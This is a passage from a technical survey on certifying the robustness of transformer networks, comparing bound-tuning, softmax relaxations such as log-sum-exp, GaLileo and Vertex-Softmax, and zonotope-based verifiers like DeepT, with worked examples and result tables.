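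The ratio of the optimised variant's running time to the baseline's doesn't grow with depth. Liu and colleagues explain that each optimisation step takes about as long as one baseline run and that the number of steps is roughly stable. They conclude that the method should scale to more complex models. But a stable ratio only means that the optimised variant scales as well as the baseline, and the baseline's running time rose 11-fold when the depth doubled from three layers to six.

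Failed queries also take the longest, because they run until they reach the step limit, whereas a successful query stops as soon as the margin bound is positive. A binary search always includes some failures, because it has to test radii that are too large.

Huang and colleagues report a smaller slowdown. Checking one radius on a three-layer model takes up to 100 seconds with tuning and up to 21 without. Each case needs about 15 such checks, so it takes at most about 25 minutes with tuning and 5 without. These figures are upper limits, and the software and hardware differ, so they don't show that this implementation is more efficient than BuFFeT.

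### Why the same method can gain 0.463% or 3.6-fold

Liu and colleagues also ran a small test at a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model. They compared lower bounds on the margin for the same sentences, word positions and radius, using 100 Adam steps that started from the baseline's planes. For each task they divided the change in the bound by the absolute value of the baseline's bound, and then averaged. The average gain was 0.463%. (The same test paired BuFFeT with a log-sum-exp bound on softmax, which raised the gain to 1.610%.)

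This result differs from the 3.6-fold gain in radius partly because one number is an average and the other is the best of many tasks. The best cases also come from models with six layers rather than three. In addition, the two tests measure different things, which alone can produce a large difference.

Suppose the baseline's lower bound on the margin at radius ε is

L(ε) = 2 − ε − ε²,

where ε² stands for the relaxation error, and suppose tuning halves that error. The effect can then be described in several ways:

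| Measure | Baseline | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin bound at ε = 0.1 | 1.890 | 1.895 | 0.3% |
| Margin bound at ε = 0.9 | 0.290 | 0.695 | 140% |
| Certified radius | 1.000 | 1.236 | 24% |

At a small radius, the relaxation error is a tiny part of the margin bound, so halving it barely changes the bound. Near the certified radius, the bound is close to zero, so the same improvement is a large percentage gain. The paper doesn't state which radius the test used, but an average gain of only 0.463% suggests that most tasks were well inside their certified radii. Both this figure and the 3.6-fold gain are therefore weak evidence of how much tuning usually helps.

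Ratios can also make small absolute gains look large. If the baseline certifies an unusually small radius for one sentence, a small increase can make it several times larger. The highest ratio among hundreds of tasks is likely to come from such a sentence.

For a typical input, the averages from Huang and colleagues are the better guide. Gains of that size clearly close little of the gap between the certified radius and the nearest successful attack. In the 2020 experiments of Shi and colleagues, the average certified ℓ₁ radius for three-layer Yelp was 0.284, while the nearest successful word substitution was 15.041 away. Adding 9.5%, the average gain on three-layer Yelp in the 2026 table, would raise the certified radius to 0.311, still about 2% of the attack distance. Even a 3.6-fold gain would bring it only to 7%. Some of the gap may not be due to the verifier, since the attack tries only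 real words.

### Why depth helps

Tuning α can affect few products in the first layer, because only the changed token's score with itself needs a relaxation. In Liu and colleagues' standard models, that score involves 512 products across the 8 heads. From the second layer on, every token varies, so tuning can affect 524,288 query–key products per layer for a 32-token sentence.

The gains can also compound across layers. If tuning makes the ranges of two factors 5% narrower, the rectangle's area shrinks by almost 10%, and so does the mean gap between the product and its plane. In the extreme case where relaxation error accounts for the whole width of the next layer's ranges, those ranges also become about 10% narrower. That layer's gap shrinks by 19%, and the gap in the layer after it by 34%. The actual effect is smaller because real ranges also reflect how much the values truly vary, which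 no relaxation can reduce.

Huang and colleagues looked for this effect directly by tuning the planes to minimise the total width of the ranges at each of the six dot-product stages in a three-layer model. They used an ℓ₂ radius of 0.3, which is larger than the average radius certified for either three-layer model, so the relaxations were already loose. The tuned ranges were narrower than the baseline's, especially in the deeper layers.

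The certified radii follow the pattern less consistently. On SST, the average ℓ₂ gain rises from 0.5% at one layer to 2.2% at two and 3.0% at three. On Yelp, it falls from 5.4% to 4.9% and then rises to 8.8%, while the ℓ₁ gain is largest at one layer. Each depth is a separately trained network, so some of the variation probably comes from differences in the weights. BuFFeT's results at six layers agree with the trend in the range widths, although the best cases may exaggerate it because baseline radii tend to be smaller in deeper networks.

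### Tuning compared with splitting

Shi, Jin and colleagues ran a harder test on small vision transformers, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with one or two layers and 3 or 6 heads. They let every pixel value change by up to 1/255. They excluded images that fixed relaxations could already certify and those for which an attack succeeded, leaving at most 100 undecided images per model. They ran α,β-CROWN on these with tuned relaxations alone, with branch and bound on the ReLUs, and with branch and bound on all nonlinear operations, including products. Branch and bound was limited to 300 seconds per image.

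| Model | Undecided images | Tuning alone | Splitting ReLUs | Splitting any operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Tuning alone certified 22 of the 300 images. Splitting the ReLUs raised this to 235, and allowing splits elsewhere added only 7 more.

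After a split, the verifier updates only the range of the value it split, so splitting a ReLU's input doesn't shrink the rectangles under the products in attention. Most of these proofs succeeded with one plane per product over the original rectangle. For shallow models and changes this small, loose ReLU bounds blocked far more proofs than loose product bounds did.

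## How tightly can softmax be bounded?

Tighter planes for the products give narrower ranges for the attention scores, but the scores then pass through softmax, which needs its own relaxation. In 2020 Shi and colleagues split softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and Liu and colleagues still did so in 2026. Each step is easy to bound, but splitting loses precision for three reasons.

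### What splitting softmax loses

In a row with two tokens whose scores s₁ and s₂ each lie in [−1, 1], each exponential lies in [0.37, 2.72] and their sum lies in [0.74, 5.44]. Dividing the first range by the second gives [0.07, 3.69] for the weight of token 1, even though weights can't exceed 1. The range is too wide because e^s₁ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and bounding them separately lets it be large in one and small in the other.

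Dividing the numerator and the denominator by e^s₁ removes this problem:

weight of token 1 = 1/(1 + e^d), with d = s₂ − s₁.

Here d lies in [−2, 2], so the weight lies in [0.119, 0.881], which is its true range.

However, bound propagation needs lines as well as ranges, and each new line adds error to the one before. The lower bound on e^d is a tangent that must not go below zero on the interval. The best allowed tangent touches the curve at d = −1 and reaches 0 at d = −2. The lower bound on the denominator is therefore 1 at that end, and the upper bound on the weight is also 1. Carried through the reciprocal, the upper bound on the weight becomes

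1 − 0.044(d + 2).

At d = 2 the line gives 0.82, while the true weight is 0.12. The line is worse than the constant 0.881 for d below about 0.72, which is more than two thirds of the interval.

The third loss comes from bounding each weight separately, which drops the constraint that the weights add up to 1. If the two tokens have values 5 and 6, the true output is a weighted average and must lie between them, but letting each weight vary independently in [0.119, 0.881] allows any output from 1.3 to 9.7.

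### Curved bounds from log-sum-exp

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, reduced the second loss by deriving convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on each weight. A verifier can then combine all the steps using these curves and replace the result with a tangent plane once, at the end.

They compared two ways of combining the steps. Let p be the weight, and let a and b be the ends of its range. If the verifier goes through the reciprocal, as before, the upper bound is

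a + (b − a)(1/a − 1/p)/(1/a − 1/b).

The alternative is to take the logarithm of the weight, which is

log p = −log(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁) + … + e^(s_K − s₁))

for a row of K tokens. The right-hand side is the negative of a log-sum-exp function, which is convex, so log p is concave in the scores. Replacing the final exponential with the line through its endpoints gives the concave upper bound

a + (b − a)(log p − log a)/(log b − log a).

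Wei and colleagues proved that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the reciprocal one for any number of tokens. For two tokens, the same holds for the lower bounds, because the reciprocal bound is a weighted harmonic mean of a and b, and the log-sum-exp bound is the geometric mean with the same weights, which is never smaller. With more tokens, either lower bound may be tighter.

In the example with two tokens, the bounds at d = 0, where the true weight is 0.5, are:

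| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| A line at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curves, through the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curves, through log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

To test the bounds in a verifier, Wei and colleagues used tangent planes at the middle of the score ranges. They trained three attention networks on MNIST and one transformer on SST. They also tried a second log-sum-exp lower bound, which first subtracts the score with the largest midpoint from all the others and works best when one token dominates. The table shows the share of test cases certified, with ℓ∞ changes of 5/256 for the images and 0.1 for the word vectors:

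| Network | A line at each step | Reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 67.8% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| MNIST, medium | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| MNIST, large | 13.0% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| SST | 45.0% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 46.8% |

On the larger image networks, the best new bound more than doubled the number of certified images. On SST, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points across the eight perturbation sizes tested. Narrower score ranges may explain the difference. In synthetic tests with 16 tokens, the step-by-step upper bound was tighter than the constant when each score could move by 0.2. When each score could move by 1, it was at least ten times looser for small weights.

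### Planes without intermediate steps

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds each softmax output directly with planes in all the scores, without using the curves. An output can be convex, concave or neither in each score, so a naive method would have to distinguish up to 3ⁿ cases for n scores. GaLileo avoids this by choosing the plane's slope for each score separately.

A token's weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. It is therefore lowest at one corner of the score box, where GaLileo's lower plane equals the weight. For each score, the plane's slope in the direction that raises the weight is the smaller of the weight's slope at that corner and its average slope along the edge to the next corner. The upper plane starts from the corner where the weight is highest. In the example above, these planes give bounds of 0.329 and 0.671 at d = 0, about as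 tight as log-sum-exp.

But the published formula isn't sound in general. Let s₁ lie in [0, 1] and s₂ in [−1, 0]. The weight of token 1 is lowest at s₁ = s₂ = 0, where it is 0.5. Moving either score alone to the other end of its range raises the weight to 0.731, so the average slope is 0.231, which is less than the slope of 0.25 at the corner. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the lower plane is 0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962, which is above the true weight of 0.881. The proof assumes that moving one score always raises the weight by at least as much as it would at the starting corner. That fails here because the weight levels off as it approaches 1.

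Unless the code used a different formula, some of the reported radii may therefore be too large. With that caveat, the average certified radii compare with those from the method of Shi and colleagues as follows, across four hidden sizes and three norms:

| Data set | Layers | Gain in certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 | 0–9% |
| SST | 6 | 16–38% |
| SST | 12 | 16–31% |
| Yelp | 3 | 13–33% |
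| Yelp | 6 | 45–191% |

The abstract reports radii up to 3.24 times as large, but the largest ratio in the main comparison is 2.91. Both methods took about the same time to run. Neither method worked well on deep models. For the narrowest SST models, GaLileo's average ℓ₂ radius fell from 0.337 with three layers to 0.0047 with twelve.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

The methods so far relax softmax without considering how the rest of the network uses the attention weights. But when a backward pass reaches an attention row, the verifier has already computed how much each weight contributes to the margin. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) uses this information to replace the relaxation with an exact calculation.

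Let c_j be the amount that token j would add to the margin if it had all the weight. This amount depends on the token's value vector and on the coefficients from the later layers. Let the score box be the set of all scores with l_j ≤ s_j ≤ u_j for every j. The verifier then needs

the minimum of c·softmax(s) = Σ c_j e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_j) over the score box.

This is the lowest possible weighted average of the c's. Working with the average as a whole keeps the shared exponentials together and ensures the weights add up to 1, so the result cannot fall below the smallest c_j.

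### Why the minimum lies at a corner

Write y_j = e^(s_j), which lies between L_j = e^(l_j) and U_j = e^(u_j). Fix all the y's except y_i. The average becomes

(c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D),

where A is the sum of the other c_j y_j and D is the sum of the other y_j. Its derivative with respect to y_i is

(c_i D − A)/(y_i + D)².

The numerator doesn't depend on y_i, so the average rises, falls or stays constant over the whole interval. We can therefore always move y_i to one of its endpoints without raising the average. Doing this for each score in turn, starting from any minimum, leads to a corner of the box with the same value. This property of ratios over boxes was already well known, but a row of K tokens has 2^K corners, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128 tokens, which is too many to check individually.

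### Why sorting leaves K + 1 candidates

Let ρ be the minimum. For every y in the box,

Σ c_j y_j / Σ y_j − ρ = Σ (c_j − ρ) y_j / Σ y_j ≥ 0.

The denominator is positive, so Σ (c_j − ρ) y_j is never negative, and it equals 0 when the average is at its minimum. A y that minimises the average therefore also minimises this sum, and we can minimise each term separately. If c_j is less than ρ, the term is smallest at y_j = U_j, and if c_j is greater than ρ, it is smallest at y_j = L_j. If c_j equals ρ, the choice of y_j makes no difference.

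The worst case gives the tokens with small c's their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. After sorting the c's from smallest to largest, the only unknown is where to switch from highest to lowest. A row of K tokens has K + 1 possible switch points, so a row of 128 tokens has 129 candidates.

The algorithm doesn't need to know ρ:

1. Sort the tokens by c_j.
2. Subtract the largest u_j from every score bound, which leaves the weights unchanged and prevents overflow.
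3. Compute running totals of U_j and c_j U_j from the left, and of L_j and c_j L_j from the right.
4. Use these totals to compute the average for each switch point, and return the smallest.

Sorting takes O(K log K) time and the other steps take O(K).

Fuzzy logic researchers had already faced this problem when averaging numbers whose weights are known only as intervals. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) credits Karnik and Mendel (2001) with a method that sorts the numbers and finds a switch point. *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* (2020) describes a later version that minimises the same ratio. The single switch point therefore predates Vertex-Softmax, although its use in transformer verification appears to be new.

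### An example with three tokens

Let c = (−2, 1, 4), already sorted. Let the lower end of every score be 0, and let the upper ends be log 2, log 4 and log 3. The exponentials then lie in [1, 2], [1, 4] and [1, 3], and there are four candidates:

| Tokens at their upper ends | Exponentials | Weighted average of the c's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| First two | 2, 4, 1 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
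| All | 2, 4, 3 | 12/9 ≈ 1.33 |

The minimum is 0.25. The other four corners give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.2, so leaving them out does no harm.

Bounding each weight separately gives a worse result. The first weight is at most 0.5, the second at least 0.167 and the third at least 0.143, so the bound is

−2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.167 + 4 × 0.143 ≈ −0.26.

These three weights add up to 0.81 instead of 1, so no scores can produce them. If the rest of the margin contributed nothing, the exact calculation would prove robustness but the separate bounds would not.

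### Why no method can do better with the same information

Vertex-Softmax returns the minimum of the weighted average over the score box, which occurs at a corner. No sound method that uses only c and the score intervals can give a higher lower bound. c and the intervals don't determine which points in the box the network can actually reach, so the bound must hold at all of them, including that corner.

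This holds for every choice of c and every score box, so a softmax relaxation based only on the score intervals can at best match Vertex-Softmax, however many planes it uses. A tighter bound needs other information, such as which scores can occur together.

### From one row to a whole network

The verifier built on this algorithm, Vertex-CROWN, uses ordinary bound propagation to compute the score intervals and a lower bound on each c_j. Each lower bound can validly replace its c_j because softmax weights are never negative. Vertex-CROWN then computes the minimum for each row and head and adds the results to a lower bound on the rest of the margin.

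A drawback of Vertex-Softmax is that the backward pass can't continue through it, because it returns a single number for each row instead of a plane that keeps some of the dependence on the input. For networks with more layers after attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore compute both the Vertex-CROWN bound and the ordinary CROWN bound for each rival class and keep the higher one. This is sound because both are valid lower bounds on the same margin.

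### Results on small image classifiers

The largest gains came from networks with one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. The models in the first four rows distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and every pixel may change by up to ε. The percentages cover only images that the network classifies correctly:

| Task | ε | Certified, CROWN | Certified, Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
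| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Two classes, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The average lower bound on the margin rose from −8.3 to 2.4 in the second row, and from −74.5 to −2.1 at ε = 0.05. The step-by-step relaxation becomes very loose when the scores have wide ranges, as the bound of −74.5 shows. The improvement varied between training runs, and resampling the three runs behind the second row gave gains from 39 to 67 percentage points.

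The gains were smaller for complete transformer blocks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the main model classified 70.8% of the test images correctly. At ε = 0.02, CROWN certified 5.6% of all test images and the combined method certified 14.0%. At ε = 0.01 the shares were 45.6% and 48.4%, and at ε = 0.03 they were 0% and 5.8%. A narrower model did better at ε = 0.02, where the certified share rose from 9.6% to 25.2%. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, where the model's accuracy was only 34.6%, the certified share at ε = 0.01 rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

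On MNIST, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image for a complete block, about 11 times as long as CROWN. Sorting and comparing the candidates took only about 0.0002 seconds of that. The verifier spent almost all the rest computing the ranges and coefficients that Vertex-Softmax needs.

### Longer rows

The researchers also ran a synthetic test with 4 to 128 tokens, using 600 random problems for each length and ε = 0.02. They compared Vertex-Softmax with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues:

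| Tokens | Certified, log-sum-exp | Certified, Vertex-Softmax | Average lower bound, log-sum-exp | Average lower bound, Vertex-Softmax | Average margin found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.270 | −0.202 | 0.254 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.428 | −0.337 | 0.161 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | −0.539 | −0.428 | 0.093 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | −0.587 | −0.466 | 0.066 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | −0.667 | −0.532 | 0.011 |

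Vertex-Softmax has the better average bound at every length, but neither method certifies anything from 32 tokens on. This is partly due to the problems themselves. At 128 tokens, the lowest margin the attack finds averages only 0.011, so even a very tight verifier would fail on many of them. But the verifier's bound is also 0.543 below that margin on average. Solving softmax exactly removed only about a fifth of the gap that log-sum-exp left.

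Vertex-Softmax was also 3 to 24 times faster than log-sum-exp in this test. The researchers compared it with their own version of GaLileo, because the original code isn't public. Their version certified slightly fewer problems than Vertex-Softmax for rows of up to 16 tokens, and at 16 tokens it took 19.2 seconds, while Vertex-Softmax took 0.03 seconds.

### Comparison with tuning and splitting

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared Vertex-CROWN with α-CROWN and with branch and bound on small attention blocks. They allowed branch and bound 600 seconds per problem:

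| Setting | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, vector length 16, ε = 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 tokens, vector length 32, ε = 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Residual block, ε = 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |
| Residual block, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 6.7% | – | 16.3% |
| Seconds per problem | 0.16–0.19 | 1.5–3.7 | 268–395 | 0.03–0.07 |

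The first two rows have only 24 problems each, so 62.5% is 15 proofs and 50% is 12. In two easier settings, Vertex-CROWN and α-CROWN certified almost the same share of problems. α-CROWN did better on the residual block at the smaller ε, where tuning could help more.

The difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in precision. Vertex-CROWN ran about 40 to 50 times faster than α-CROWN in these settings and thousands of times faster than branch and bound. Branch and bound found no counterexamples in the first two settings, but it left 25 of the 48 problems undecided and ended in an error on 4 others, so more time or memory might have produced more proofs.

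### What remains loose

The score box treats the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same input. Suppose all the scores in the three-token example rise together, so that their exponentials are 1 + t, 1 + 3t and 1 + 2t for some t between 0 and 1. The weighted average is then (3 + 9t)/(3 + 6t), which is never below 1. Vertex-Softmax still returns a lower bound of 0.25, because its worst case raises the first score while the other two stay at their lowest.

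Scores also vary together with values. Suppose one token's score and value both equal x, where x is in [−1, 1], and the other token's score and value are both 0. The lowest possible output is −0.27, at x = −1. Vertex-Softmax combines the first token's lowest value, −1, with its highest score, 1, and returns a lower bound of −0.73. No input produces that combination, because the token's score always equals its value.

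Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured these effects on tiny networks, where a fine grid of inputs gives a good estimate of the true minimum. With a single attention row, solving softmax exactly raised the bound by 0.048 compared with log-sum-exp, but the bound was still 0.205 too low. Treating the values separately from the scores caused 0.157 of this gap, and treating the scores as independent caused the remaining 0.048. In a network with two rows, the remaining gap was 0.379, of which 0.151 came from minimising each row separately, which allows each row to have a different worst-case input.

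Layers after attention loosen the bound further. The verifier has to relax them before it can compute the c's, so errors from that relaxation carry over into the softmax step. In another of the tiny networks, relaxing a ReLU layer after attention caused a gap of 0.625. All the trained models in these experiments had a single transformer block and no layer normalisation, so the results don't show how well the method works when errors carry over from earlier blocks.

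## Do zonotopes offer a better balance of precision and speed?

Any bound tighter than Vertex-Softmax has to use information about which scores and values can occur together. A zonotope is a set that stores some of this information. It writes every number in the network in terms of one shared list of noise symbols η₁, η₂, …, which vary independently between −1 and 1:

x = c + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_Eη_E.

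The centre c is a constant, and g_i is how far x moves with symbol i, so x ranges from c − Σ|g_i| to c + Σ|g_i|. Finding the ranges of N numbers therefore takes time proportional to N times the number of symbols (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025, *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*).

Zonotopes handle linear layers exactly. In the earlier example with x₁ = η₁ and x₂ = η₂, the layer gives y₁ = η₁ + η₂ and y₂ = η₁ − η₂. Their sum is 2η₁, which has the correct range of [−2, 2], whereas intervals gave [−4, 4].

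### Each relaxation adds a symbol

To pass a nonlinear function, the verifier encloses its graph between two parallel lines. It keeps the line midway between them and adds a new symbol for the remaining error. For h = ReLU(η₁), the two lines are 0.5η₁ and 0.5η₁ + 0.5, so

h = 0.5η₁ + 0.25 + 0.25η₂.

If a later layer computes h − h, the symbols cancel and the result is exactly 0. The forward method described earlier stored separate lower and upper functions for h and got [−1, 1] for the same expression.

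However, the lines must be parallel, as in CROWN's predecessor, Fast-Lin. Zonotopes are also not always tighter than intervals. The zonotope for h has the range [−0.5, 1], although a ReLU's output is never negative and a plain interval would give [0, 1]. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), richer shapes allow more relaxations that can't be ranked against each other, and it is hard to predict which will work well.

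### Adding ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls

An ordinary zonotope can describe an ℓ∞ region exactly but has to enclose an ℓ₂ ball in something larger, such as a box. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, removed this limitation with the multi-norm zonotope, on which they built a verifier called DeepT. It adds a second group of symbols φ that are bounded jointly:

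x = c + a·φ + g·η, with ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1 and every η_i between −1 and 1.

The range of x is c ± (‖a‖_q + ‖g‖₁), where ℓq is the dual norm. Suppose a word vector with 256 coordinates may move by up to ε in the ℓ₂ norm, and the network adds up the coordinates. A box around the ℓ₂ ball of allowed moves would let the sum change by up to 256ε, but the multi-norm zonotope gives the true limit, 16ε.

### Multiplying two zonotopes

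Let x = c_x + Σ a_iη_i and y = c_y + Σ b_iη_i. Their product is

xy = c_xc_y + Σ (c_xb_i + c_ya_i)η_i + (Σ a_iη_i)(Σ b_jη_j).

The first two parts already have the form of a zonotope. The last part contains the cross terms η_iη_j, which the verifier bounds and replaces with a new symbol.

The fast way to bound the cross terms is to multiply the two half-widths, ε_x = Σ|a_i| and ε_y = Σ|b_i|, which gives the range −ε_xε_y to ε_xε_y. The resulting lower and upper planes are exactly the mixed McCormick planes at α = ½.

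The precise way collects terms with the same pair of symbols before bounding them:

Σ a_ib_iη_i² + Σ (a_ib_j + a_jb_i)η_iη_j, with the second sum over i < j.

Each η_i² lies in [0, 1], and each η_iη_j lies in [−1, 1]. This can give tighter bounds than all four McCormick planes together, because those planes treat the factors as independent:

| Product | True range | All four McCormick planes | Zonotope, fast | Zonotope, precise |
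|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(4 − x), x in [1, 3] | [3, 4] | [3, 5] | [3, 5] | [3, 4] |
| η₁² | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| (η₁ − η₂)² | [0, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−2, 4] |

The last row is still too wide because the precise method bounds η₁², η₂² and η₁η₂ separately.

Zonotopes can also give a looser bound than a tuned plane. For q = x and k = 4 − x, the true maximum of qk − 2q is 1, and the plane with α = 0 gives exactly this bound. The precise zonotope gives 2, because its tilt is fixed before the verifier processes the later layer that subtracts 2q.

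For an attention score, the verifier can sum the cross terms of all d products, then represent the total with one new symbol. With E symbols, the linear part takes about 2dE multiplications and the precise bound about dE². For d = 64 and 1,000 symbols, the linear part takes 128,000 multiplications per score and the precise bound 64 million. Winninger and colleagues also describe a faster product that replaces one factor's symbols with its range. For x(4 − x), it gives the range [−1, 9], so it loses most of the advantage of using zonotopes.

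### What shared symbols do for softmax

In the earlier example with two tokens, the values were 5 and 6 and each weight lay in [0.119, 0.881]. Separate intervals allowed outputs from 1.3 to 9.7. If the verifier instead encloses each weight between parallel lines in the score difference d, it gets

w₁ ≈ 0.5 − 0.19d and w₂ ≈ 0.5 + 0.19d,

each with an error of at most 0.041. When d changes, one weight rises as the other falls, and the output range shrinks to [4.67, 6.33]. Writing w₂ as 1 − w₁ narrows it to [5.08, 5.92]. The true range is [5.12, 5.88].

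Shared symbols also help where Vertex-Softmax was loose. In the example where a token's score and value both equal x, the true minimum is −0.27, and Vertex-Softmax gives a lower bound of −0.73. A zonotope with the precise product gives −0.51. The fast product gives −0.74, which is no better than treating score and value separately.

With more tokens, softmax is usually bounded using exponentials and a reciprocal, whose enclosures must stay positive. Winninger and colleagues limit the tangent point for the exponential much as Shi and colleagues did, and place the one for a reciprocal on [l, u] no further left than u/2. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) reports that without such precautions, the denominator's range crosses zero when the scores vary widely, and the certificate fails. It solves this by using log-sum-exp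 and subtracting class scores while they still share symbols. DeepT had a sound treatment of softmax for sets in 2021, although the 2026 paper says there was no earlier one. The zonotope library boundlab reuses DeepT's softmax.

### How the symbols accumulate

Zonotopes avoid the doubling of planes in the same way as other practical verifiers, by keeping one relaxation per operation. The number of symbols therefore grows in proportion to the number of relaxed operations. In a model of the size that Shi and colleagues used, with 32 tokens, one layer can add:

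- 4,096 symbols for the attention scores;
- about 8,300 for softmax;
- 8,192 for the weighted averages of the values;
- up to 16,384 for the ReLUs.

That comes to about 37,000 symbols per layer, or 444,000 after twelve layers. This is far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ planes for a single score, but each number in the network needs a coefficient for every symbol. The coefficients for the 8,192 entries of the token vectors alone would take up 1.2 gigabytes after one layer and 14.5 after twelve. For ViT-Base, the symbols from one attention layer would need almost a terabyte.

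In return, a single forward pass yields all the intermediate ranges, without the many extra passes that backward propagation needs.

### Merging symbols

To limit memory, a verifier can keep the k symbols with the largest total effect and replace the others. For each number, it adds up the absolute coefficients of the replaced symbols and uses the sum as the coefficient of a new symbol that appears only in that number. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes this kind of step as order reduction by outer approximation. The result encloses the old set, so the method remains sound. N numbers then have at most k + N symbols, however many layers came before.

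Suppose x = 5 + η₁ + 0.1η₂ and y = 3 + η₁ + 0.1η₂, so that x − y is always 2. Merging η₂ gives

x = 5 + η₁ + 0.1η₃ and y = 3 + η₁ + 0.1η₄.

Each number keeps its old range, but x − y can now be anywhere in [1.8, 2.2]. If the verifier merged every symbol, only intervals would remain. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the verifier should merge symbols before the two paths separate. Otherwise the paths won't share the new symbols, and errors that could have cancelled will add up.

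*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured the effect of limiting the number of zonotope symbols in recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. It measured the greatest distance at which at least half of the documents kept a tenth of the radius certified at distance 1. This distance grew with the number of symbols allowed and reached 1,024 tokens, the longest distance tested. The result comes from one training run, and the networks had no attention. Zonotopes helped less, and didn't always beat intervals, in models where intervals already tracked the passage of time exactly.

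### What DeepT achieved

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT can certify average radii 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. They also certified sentences against synonym attacks, which can replace any or all of the words with synonyms. Ten words with four synonyms each allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, variants of a sentence. A zonotope can enclose all of them at once. In the experiments, checking the variants of a sentence one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification.

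According to eth-sri's *DeepT* code repository, running the fast version, DeepT-Fast, and the baseline requires a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. Reproducing all the experiments requires 24 gigabytes. A university group could afford this hardware in 2021. The introductory example in the repository's guide is a six-layer transformer.

Huang and colleagues later judged DeepT's precision less favourably. They say its verification results are no better than those of backward propagation, but that it is notably more efficient. They give no measurements to support this.

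The two assessments may refer to different baselines. The baseline named in DeepT's repository is CROWN-BaF, the combined forward and backward method of Shi and colleagues. Its forward steps through attention lose cancellations that a zonotope's shared symbols keep, and the loss can build up with depth. A purely backward pass also keeps these cancellations. In addition, it allows each relaxation to be chosen by the sign of its effect on the margin, while a zonotope's relaxations must be fixed earlier. So a 28-fold gain over the combined method doesn't imply a gain over a purely backward one. In 2020 the combined method was almost as precise as the backward one, but only on small, shallow models.

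### Sets that can represent products exactly

Multiplication is inexact for ordinary zonotopes, but polynomial zonotopes make it exact by keeping cross terms such as η₁η₂ instead of rounding them off, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) explains. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes with added constraints to represent query–key products exactly, though it still has to relax softmax. Its main synthetic model has two layers, four tokens and 1,218 parameters.

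Keeping the products causes rapid growth again, this time in the number of polynomial terms. A polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 symbols can have 501,501 terms, and every further multiplication raises the degree. The verifier must also eventually bound the polynomial, which is much harder than adding up absolute values.

Winninger and colleagues studied hybrid constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints and symbols that can only be −1 or 1. These can represent a ReLU exactly, but finding a range then requires solving a mixed-integer program. They replaced this program with a dual problem that can be solved in polynomial time and gives looser but still valid ranges. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 symbols, storing only the nonzero entries cut memory from about 10 gigabytes to 300 megabytes. They say the method needs more work before it can be used for large language models.

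Their product rule also needs correcting. For x in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 0], with constraints on sets centred at 0, the published formula gives 0 as the only possible product, but xy is −1 when x = 1 and y = −1.

### Set-based tools in 2025 and 2026

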